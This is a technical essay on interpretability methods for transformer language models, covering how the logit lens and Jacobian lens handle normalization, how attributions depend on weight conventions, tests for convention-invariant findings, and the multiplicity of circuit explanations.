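A lens has to apply the final normalization layer's gain exactly once. Suppose the normalized vector is (1, 1), the gain is (3, 0.5), and the unembedding vectors of two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The correct logits are 3 and 1. Leaving the gain out gives 1 and 2, which reverses the prediction. Applying it twice gives 9 and 0.5, which makes the model look far more certain than it is.

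Both errors are easy to make when one library loads the model and another supplies the lens. The tuned lens is a variant of the logit lens that adds a trained correction for each layer. A tutorial for the Tuned Lens package loads GPT-2 through TransformerLens with folding turned off because, according to a comment in the code, the lens applies the final layer norm itself. If the analyst left folding on and the lens used the original gain, the calculation would apply the gain twice.

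The tutorial keeps the default setting, which centres the weights that write to the residual stream. This doesn't affect an ordinary logit lens, because the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. A trained correction acts before that subtraction, so one trained on raw activations may give slightly different readings on centred ones.

An analyst can catch a missing or repeated gain by applying the logit lens to the last layer, where it must reproduce the model's log-probabilities. This check shows only that the final normalization and unembedding are applied correctly, not that readings at earlier layers are meaningful.

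#### The bias and common words

In LayerNorm models, the final normalization also has a bias b, which adds b · u_t to the logit of token t whatever the input. Folding turns these constants into an explicit unembedding bias. In GPT-2 small, these constants correlate at 0.66 with log token frequency, so they push every reading towards common tokens such as commas and short words.

The bias can have a large effect on a lens. In an independent test of the logit lens at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, the model's own top prediction had a median rank of 43 with the bias and 910 without it. Much of the lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from a constant that was the same for every text. Including the bias is legitimate because it is part of the model's output, but an analyst who wants to know what an activation contributes should compare the reading with the one the bias gives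 alone.

An attribution of a prediction to components should list the normalization layer's bias separately, because the bias belongs to no component. An analyst who passes each component through the complete normalization layer adds the bias once per component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and two embeddings, so the total would include the bias 158 times. Every component's score would be wrong by the same amount, which preserves their order but can change their signs and their shares of the total.

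### When raw weights give wrong attributions

TransformerLens recommends processed weights for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, on the grounds that raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". To test this claim, write c for the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, m for the mean of its entries, and σ for the standard deviation of the final residual vector. With raw weights, the component's contribution to the logit of token t is:

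(1/σ) Σ_i (c_i − m) g_i u_t,i

Here g_i is the final gain and u_t,i is entry i of the unembedding vector. Folding multiplies g_i into u_t,i ahead of time and centring subtracts m ahead of time, and neither changes the result.

For example, let c be (4, 2, 0), σ be 2, the gain be (3, 1, 1) and the unembedding vector be (1, 0, 0). The mean of c is 2, so the contribution is (4 − 2)/2 × 3 = 3. On processed weights, c becomes (2, 0, −2) and the unembedding vector becomes (2, −1, −1). Their dot product is 6, and dividing by 2 gives 3 again.

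The warning is correct for code that only takes the dot product of the component with the unembedding vector and divides by σ. This shortcut works on processed weights, but on raw weights it gives 4/2 × 1 = 2 because it omits the gain and the mean subtraction. The logit lens is also correct on raw weights if the analyst applies the complete final normalization, including the gain.

Raw and processed scores can still differ in two ways when the analyst uses the complete formula. Scores for a single logit differ because the processed unembedding is centred, and in this case the raw score is misleading. Scores for individual heads can differ because processing moves the value biases out of the heads. Both head scores are valid, but the processed one includes only the part of the head's output that varies between inputs or positions. In a model with RMSNorm and no value biases, the raw and processed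 attributions for a difference between two logits are identical.

### The divisor that no convention removes

All of these formulas divide by σ, which depends on the input and on every component at once. An analyst can fold gains, biases and mean subtraction into the weights, but not σ, because it changes from one token to the next.

The usual solution is to freeze the normalization by recording σ during the actual run and treating it as a constant, which makes the logit an exact sum of contributions. The analyst should record σ separately at each position, because a text's first token often has an unusually long residual vector. In GPT-2 Medium, its length reaches about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions.

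The logit lens divides by each layer's own σ, so the change between two readings isn't the contribution of the layer in between. A reading can fall even when that layer doesn't write against the token. Suppose the residual vector has a dot product of 10 with a token's unembedding vector, and σ is 1. If the next layer writes nothing along that vector but raises σ by 4.5 per cent, the reading falls from 10 to 9.57.

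Freezing the divisor also gives a different answer from deleting the component. For example, suppose a model with RMSNorm has a final residual vector of (7, 1) and two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector's root-mean-square size is 5, so the difference between the logits is (7 − 1)/5 = 1.2. If one component wrote (6, 2) to the residual vector, it contributes (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8 of that difference when the divisor is frozen. Deleting the component leaves (1, −1), which has a root-mean-square size of 1, and the difference rises to 2, so the component's effect measured by deletion is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8.

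The signs are opposite because the large component was shrinking everything else in the stream. The frozen score measures the component's share of the sum the model computed, while deletion measures the effect of changing that sum. Both have the same value in every equivalent version of the network, so the difference in sign doesn't come from convention.

#### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's frozen attribution to the correct next token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector. The average absolute error was 49 per cent of the average absolute effect (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent).

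They measured single logits, so the percentage depends on whether the unembedding is centred. If deleting a head lowers σ by 1 per cent, all the logits grow by about 1 per cent. A raw logit of −100 then moves by 1, but a centred logit of 10 moves by only 0.1. Most of the larger movement may be the same for all tokens, so it would not change the prediction. Repeating the test with differences between logits would show how much of the error affects the prediction.

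Some neurons affect the output almost entirely by changing the divisor, σ. Earlier researchers found "confidence neurons" in GPT-2's last MLP layer, which have large weights but affect all logits nearly equally. Such a neuron can raise σ, which shrinks the differences between logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.98. Doubling σ halves the logits to 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.88. An attribution that holds σ fixed gives the neuron a score near zero against any sensible baseline.

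Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, one neuron at a time. This changed the loss in the original model but not in a version without LayerNorm, which supports the view that these neurons act through normalization.

#### Removing LayerNorm by retraining

The version without LayerNorm was made by replacing σ with a fixed average, one normalization layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model on web text. Replacing every σ at once ruined the model. An extra penalty for differences between the standard deviations of residual vectors at different positions made the process stable enough for the larger models.

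The table gives the resulting increase in loss over the better of two baselines, the original model and one fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm kept in place:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | OpenWebText | Filtered version of the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

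The filter removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data. Without the filter, the XL model's average loss on the Pile was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Its median loss was close to the original's (1.09 compared with 1.01), so a few sequences with extremely confident wrong predictions accounted for most of the increase in the average. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap in loss.

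With a constant divisor, frozen attribution and deletion agree exactly, and the error in GPT-2 Small fell from 49 per cent to zero. Fine-tuning alone didn't reduce the error, which was 58 per cent in the control model that kept LayerNorm. But removing LayerNorm changes the model rather than the convention, so an exact attribution in the new model is only indirect evidence about the old one. The new model's predictions are different and more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

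Removing LayerNorm didn't improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the estimate's error, because moving a vector along its own direction doesn't change the normalized output, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Baroni and colleagues tested the estimate on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, at the residual stream before each layer. The error was slightly larger in the model without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned control, by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. On this task at least, most of the error must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax or the MLPs.

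### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning at an intermediate layer as at the end. When this fails, rewriting the model in other coordinates can't help, because every layer has to share the same rotation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how the model itself carries directions forward. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the activation x at layer ℓ by a matrix J_ℓ before the usual final steps:

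lens(x) = softmax(norm(x J_ℓ) U)

J_ℓ is the average derivative of late residual vectors with respect to the residual vector at layer ℓ, taken over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later positions. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. Rotating the residual stream by G changes J_ℓ to G⁻¹ J_ℓ G, but the rotations cancel in the token readings, so the readings are the same for every equivalent version of the network.

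The J-lens learns no bias, but it keeps the model's final normalization, including any bias in it. The tuned lens learns a linear map and a bias for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the map was close to the identity, and removing the bias made the tuned lens almost identical to the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every input.

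The researchers tested the lenses on prompts where the model has to compute a concept that appears in neither the input nor the output, such as Mars when the answer is "red". The J-lens ranked these hidden concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction from either other lens. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token prediction through most of the network, which the researchers attribute to its purpose.

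#### Scores for single tokens

The softmax shift does not affect how the J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary, but it can change the score of a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also use J_ℓ u_t as a direction for token t, and compare it with the activation by dot product or cosine. Suppose J_ℓ is the identity and the only two tokens have unembedding vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The activation (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.95 with the first token's vector, which suggests a strong match. But both tokens get a logit of 3, so they are equally likely. After centring, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is zero.

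The same applies to the "J-space", the set of points that a few of these directions can form when added with positive weights. The reported median share of a concept vector's variance in the J-space is 6 to 7 per cent. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector would leave all predictions unchanged, but it would move every direction and could change that percentage. Such figures therefore need a stated convention for the unembedding. Swapping two concepts is less sensitive to this convention because the edit moves the activation along the difference between their directions, where the shared part cancels, though the size of the edit can still change.

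Dot products also omit the final divisor, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as "a data-dependent normalization factor". Omitting it doesn't change the order of tokens at one position, but scores at two positions are comparable only after each is divided by its own position's divisor. If the gain isn't folded into the unembedding, the dot products omit that too, which can change the order of tokens.

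Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, raises a related concern about the ranked lists. Tokens with longer unembedding vectors have more variable logits, so they may reach the top more often. Analysts can't treat these lengths as an arbitrary convention, because changing one relative to the others changes the model's probabilities. Comparing a token's score with its usual score on other texts would correct for the difference. Nanda also points out that J-lens versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens on the hidden-concept tests. Most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions.

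#### The failed replication on GPT-2

In the independent GPT-2 test mentioned earlier, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. It ranked the model's top next token lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Subtracting the final bias from both lenses didn't change the outcome in the small model, and neither did fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30.

Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weakest at next-token prediction, so these results don't contradict theirs. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next several tokens, by about 8 to 9 nats of log-probability. This result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages over later positions. The test didn't measure whether the J-lens finds hidden intermediate concepts, and small models may compute few of them. It is therefore good evidence against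 using the J-lens to predict GPT-2's text, but only weak evidence about using it on larger models.

Two details of the test bear on normalization. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the J-lens's typical median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408. Those positions include the first token, which has an unusually large residual vector. In another variant, the tester kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J_ℓ. The J-lens then scored better on rank than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, even though its top predictions barely depended on the text. It produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic filler. The remaining entries in J_ℓ traced to two of GPT-2's outlier coordinates.

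Small differences in how an analyst builds the lens can also go unnoticed. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all gave plausible readings and were exposed only by comparison with a published lens. One attempt recorded the vector entering a layer instead of the vector leaving it, and the result still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens. The choice of endpoint was another pitfall, because the published lens takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, not the last layer's.

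## Testing whether a finding survives a change of convention

A reviewer can check whether a published finding depends on convention by rewriting the model and repeating the analysis. Sweeney proposes a short version of this test for findings that name coordinates. An exact rewriting should preserve the model's behaviour and change the coordinate names, and mapping back should restore them. The same idea extends to other findings:

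1. State the claim as a quantity that someone else could compute, including the model, the layer, the texts and the exact point where the analyst reads the activations.
2. List the changes the architecture permits, and pick out those that act on this quantity.
3. Draw one of these changes at random, record it, and rewrite the weights.
4. Run both versions on the same texts and check that the logits agree to rounding error.
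5. Make a change that the architecture does not permit, and check that the logits no longer agree.
6. Rerun the whole method on the permitted version, retraining every probe, dictionary or fitted map.
7. Call the result invariant if it is the same, covariant if it agrees after mapping back, and tied to the convention if it does neither.

A finding can pass by default if the reviewer skips step 2. For example, relabelling the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's number, so it can't test a claim about neuron 2,141. Testing that claim requires reordering the neurons. Testing one kind of change at a time also makes it easier to tell which kind caused a failure.

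Low precision can hide mistakes in step 4. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) repeated some measurements in bfloat16 with a different batch size and found discrepancies of up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. The reviewer should therefore use 32-bit arithmetic. Step 5 guards against a different mistake, such as code that loads the original weights twice, which would make the logits agree perfectly without testing the change of convention.

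Translating an old probe into the new coordinates gives the same scores as a matter of algebra, so the reviewer should retrain the probe to see whether the method would have led to the same finding. Some fitted parts, such as SAEs, also vary between training runs. The reviewer should retrain these on the unchanged model too and use the variation between runs as a baseline.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst claims that ten of the 2,048 residual coordinates at layer 12 of a Llama-style model with RMSNorm carry sentiment. A logistic regression probe on all the coordinates classifies held-out film reviews with 0.92 accuracy, and a probe on only the ten coordinates with the largest weights reaches 0.84. Setting those ten to zero lowers the model's own accuracy on the reviews from 0.90 to 0.78.

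The claim's three quantities are the list of ten coordinates, the accuracy of 0.84 and the drop of 0.12. Changes inside heads and MLP layers don't reach the residual stream, so the reviewer can ignore them. That leaves signed permutations, rotations after folding, and changes to the stream's overall size.

The reviewer first applies a random signed permutation, which should move the logits by at most about 0.0001. The reviewer then makes the disallowed change by relabeling everything except one MLP layer's output weights. This should move the logits by far more than rounding error.

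After retraining, the new list of ten should share almost no entries with the old one (0.05 on average). Mapping the indices back should restore all ten, though about half of their probe weights will have changed sign. The accuracy of 0.84 and the drop of 0.12 should stay the same. The list is therefore covariant under signed permutations, while the accuracy and the drop are invariant.

Doubling the stream's activations may change the probe slightly, because the same predictions then need weights half as large and a penalty on large weights has less effect. Dividing the activations by their typical length before training prevents this.

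Next, the reviewer folds the gains and applies a random rotation. The probe on all coordinates should still reach 0.92, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights that the penalty usually measures. The probe on the ten largest coordinates should do much worse. To estimate how much worse, the reviewer can assume that the two classes are equally common and that every coordinate has the same amount of independent, normally distributed noise. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(D/2). Here D is the distance between the average positive and average negative activations, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the normal probability function from the definition of GELU.

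| Coordinates available to the probe | Share of D² | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 100% | 2.80 | 0.92 |
| Original ten | 50% | 1.98 | 0.84 |
| Best ten after a random rotation | about 5% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

No relabelling turns the new list into the old one, but the reviewer can still recover the effects by translating the ten original axes into ten directions in the rotated model. A probe on the activations' projections onto those directions again reaches 0.84, and removing the projections again lowers the model's accuracy by 0.12. The ten-dimensional subspace is therefore covariant, but its alignment with ten single coordinates is specific to the stored version of the model.

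That alignment may still be a real result of training, and the rotated copies can test this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random rotations as a low-compute null model, which shows what a method finds when the structure of interest is absent. If the ten best stored coordinates beat the ten best in each of 20 rotated copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A gap as large as 0.84 versus 0.62 would be good evidence that training had concentrated sentiment on a few stored axes.

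### What passing does not show

A finding can pass every step and still be wrong about what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, in which a probe classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. A random network permits the same changes as a trained one, so this probe's accuracy could pass the test too. The reviewer of the ten coordinates should also run the method on a copy of the model with random weights.

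Causal effects can mislead in a similar way. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Reordering or rescaling neurons leaves zero unchanged, so this result holds in every equivalent version of the model. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so although the model depended on their usual values, there was no sign that they held information about a particular city.

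Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish evidence of correlation, evidence from interventions, and evidence about what would have happened on one specific input. They checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the method supported. Making a correlation independent of convention doesn't solve this problem, because it adds no evidence of causation.

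### Quantities that move and their replacements

| Reported quantity | Change that moves it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of a ReLU or gated neuron | Rescaling the neuron | Gradient times activation |
| Value of one residual coordinate | Reordering, sign flip or rotation | Projection onto that axis, translated as a direction |
| Length of a residual vector | Rescaling the stream; centring | Ratio of centred lengths at two layers |
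| Cosine between two keys | Invertible change inside the head | Attention weights |
| Composition score between heads | Folding and centring | The same score on folded weights, centred for LayerNorm |
| Cosine between a probe and a steering vector | Unequal stretch | Their dot product |
| Contribution to a single logit | Adding a constant to every logit | Contribution to the difference between two logits |
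| Effect of setting a head's output to zero | Moving the value bias | Effect of replacing the output with its average |
| Strength of an SAE feature | Rescaling the feature | Strength as a share of the feature's maximum |
| Relative decoder norm in a crosscoder | Rescaling one model's stream | The same norm after dividing each model's activations by their median length |
| Kurtosis of residual coordinates | Rotation | None; report the stored version |

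Some of these replacements measure something slightly different. Attention weights, for example, show which positions a head reads from, but not whether two keys are similar. An analyst who needs the original quantity can keep it and state the convention.

### What follows from a failure

The strictest view makes symmetry part of the definition of interpretability. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a model interpretable for a given user only if it satisfies four conditions:

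- Inference equivariance: running the model and translating its output into the user's terms gives the same result as translating the input first and predicting with the user's mental model.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information about the input that the task requires.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts have the same meaning as the user's.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

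For example, a model that computes a probabilistic version of XOR fails for a student who can reason only about linear models, but not for a researcher who can also reason about piecewise-linear ones.

These conditions relate a model to its user, and none of them involves rewriting the weights. Like the test above, they follow the principle that an explanation should keep its meaning under changes that don't matter.

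Joshi and colleagues object that the framework doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry leads to concrete failures of existing methods, and that favouring symmetries humans find interpretable could cause researchers to overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour. Neither is a strong objection to tests that rewrite weights, because these tests don't refer to human concepts and the failures they reveal are concrete. For example, folding and centring replaced most of the links that ranked strongest by composition score in GPT-2 small. The second objection is more serious for the concept condition, since a model may use variables that people have no word for.

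A later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), answers part of the first objection. It reduces the conditions to three and turns each into a constraint that measures how far a model violates it. Under one condition, the model's score for "size" must rise when a change to the input makes an object larger in the user's view, but the amount is "an arbitrary convention even for humans". Rescaling an SAE feature by a positive factor would therefore not affect whether it meets this condition.

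The paper counts SAEs, the logit lens and activation patching as meeting none of the three conditions, because they analyse a finished model without constraining what it computes. Its theory is therefore more useful for designing new models than for judging a measurement on an existing one.

Research on privileged bases suggests a more lenient view. Training produces one specific set of weights, so a measurement that depends on that set, such as kurtosis, can still be a fact about the weights or the optimizer.

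Sweeney adds an argument based on AdamW's running averages of squared gradients. After a signed permutation, these averages only need reordering, so training can resume exactly where it stopped, apart from rounding. After a rotation, computing the new averages would require products of different weights' gradients, which AdamW doesn't store. A rotated copy can therefore give the same outputs as the original but learn differently when training resumes. Sweeney derived this algebraically but did not test it by resuming training.

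A failed test counts against a claim about the function the model computes, but not necessarily against a claim about a particular checkpoint. How much invariance a finding needs depends on how it will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier needs activations to be identified only up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual element.

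### Whether circuits are identifiable

The test assumes that an exact change relates the versions it compares. Explanations of a single, unchanged network can also conflict. A behaviour is identifiable if only one explanation of it meets the chosen criteria. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces the behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the basis of an internal variable, and adjusting the functions around it to match, gives another equally faithful circuit. The test can detect this kind of ambiguity, but explanations can be ambiguous in other ways.

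Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched for explanations of a small network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers had fixed beforehand which activations count as 1 and which as 0, so swapping those labels doesn't explain the number.

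When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one interpretation.

Language models have too many possible circuits to search exhaustively, but researchers can look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes "Mary and John" sentences when everything outside it is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits were 100 per cent accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

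Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, but one of their own checks makes this less certain. Deleting the first circuit leaves about 93 per cent of the second, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent, roughly chance. Either the shared connections are essential or the remaining parts of the model interfere with the second circuit. The search may therefore have found a subnetwork that works when everything else is set to zero, which might not be how the full model works.

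The effect of setting an attention head's output to zero depends on where GPT-2's value biases are stored, which is a matter of convention. Two equivalent versions of the model could therefore yield different circuits. Replacing the output with its average avoids this problem.

Yavuz found alternatives within small groups of neurons. The study followed up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested three smaller models on similar two-step questions, setting 12 selected neurons to the values they had on a question about the first step, such as who the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

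Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference on their own. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model originally favoured the right answer by less than 4 logits, but on only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with the model's confidence is tentative.

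*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. An analyst who reports only one circuit may therefore mislead readers about what the others would do.

Méloux and colleagues say analysts can respond either by accepting several explanations, as long as each one supports prediction or control, or by adopting stricter criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence. It also gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally simple explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

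More demanding interventions can shrink the set of candidate explanations, but may not reduce it to one. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of locating them in the network.
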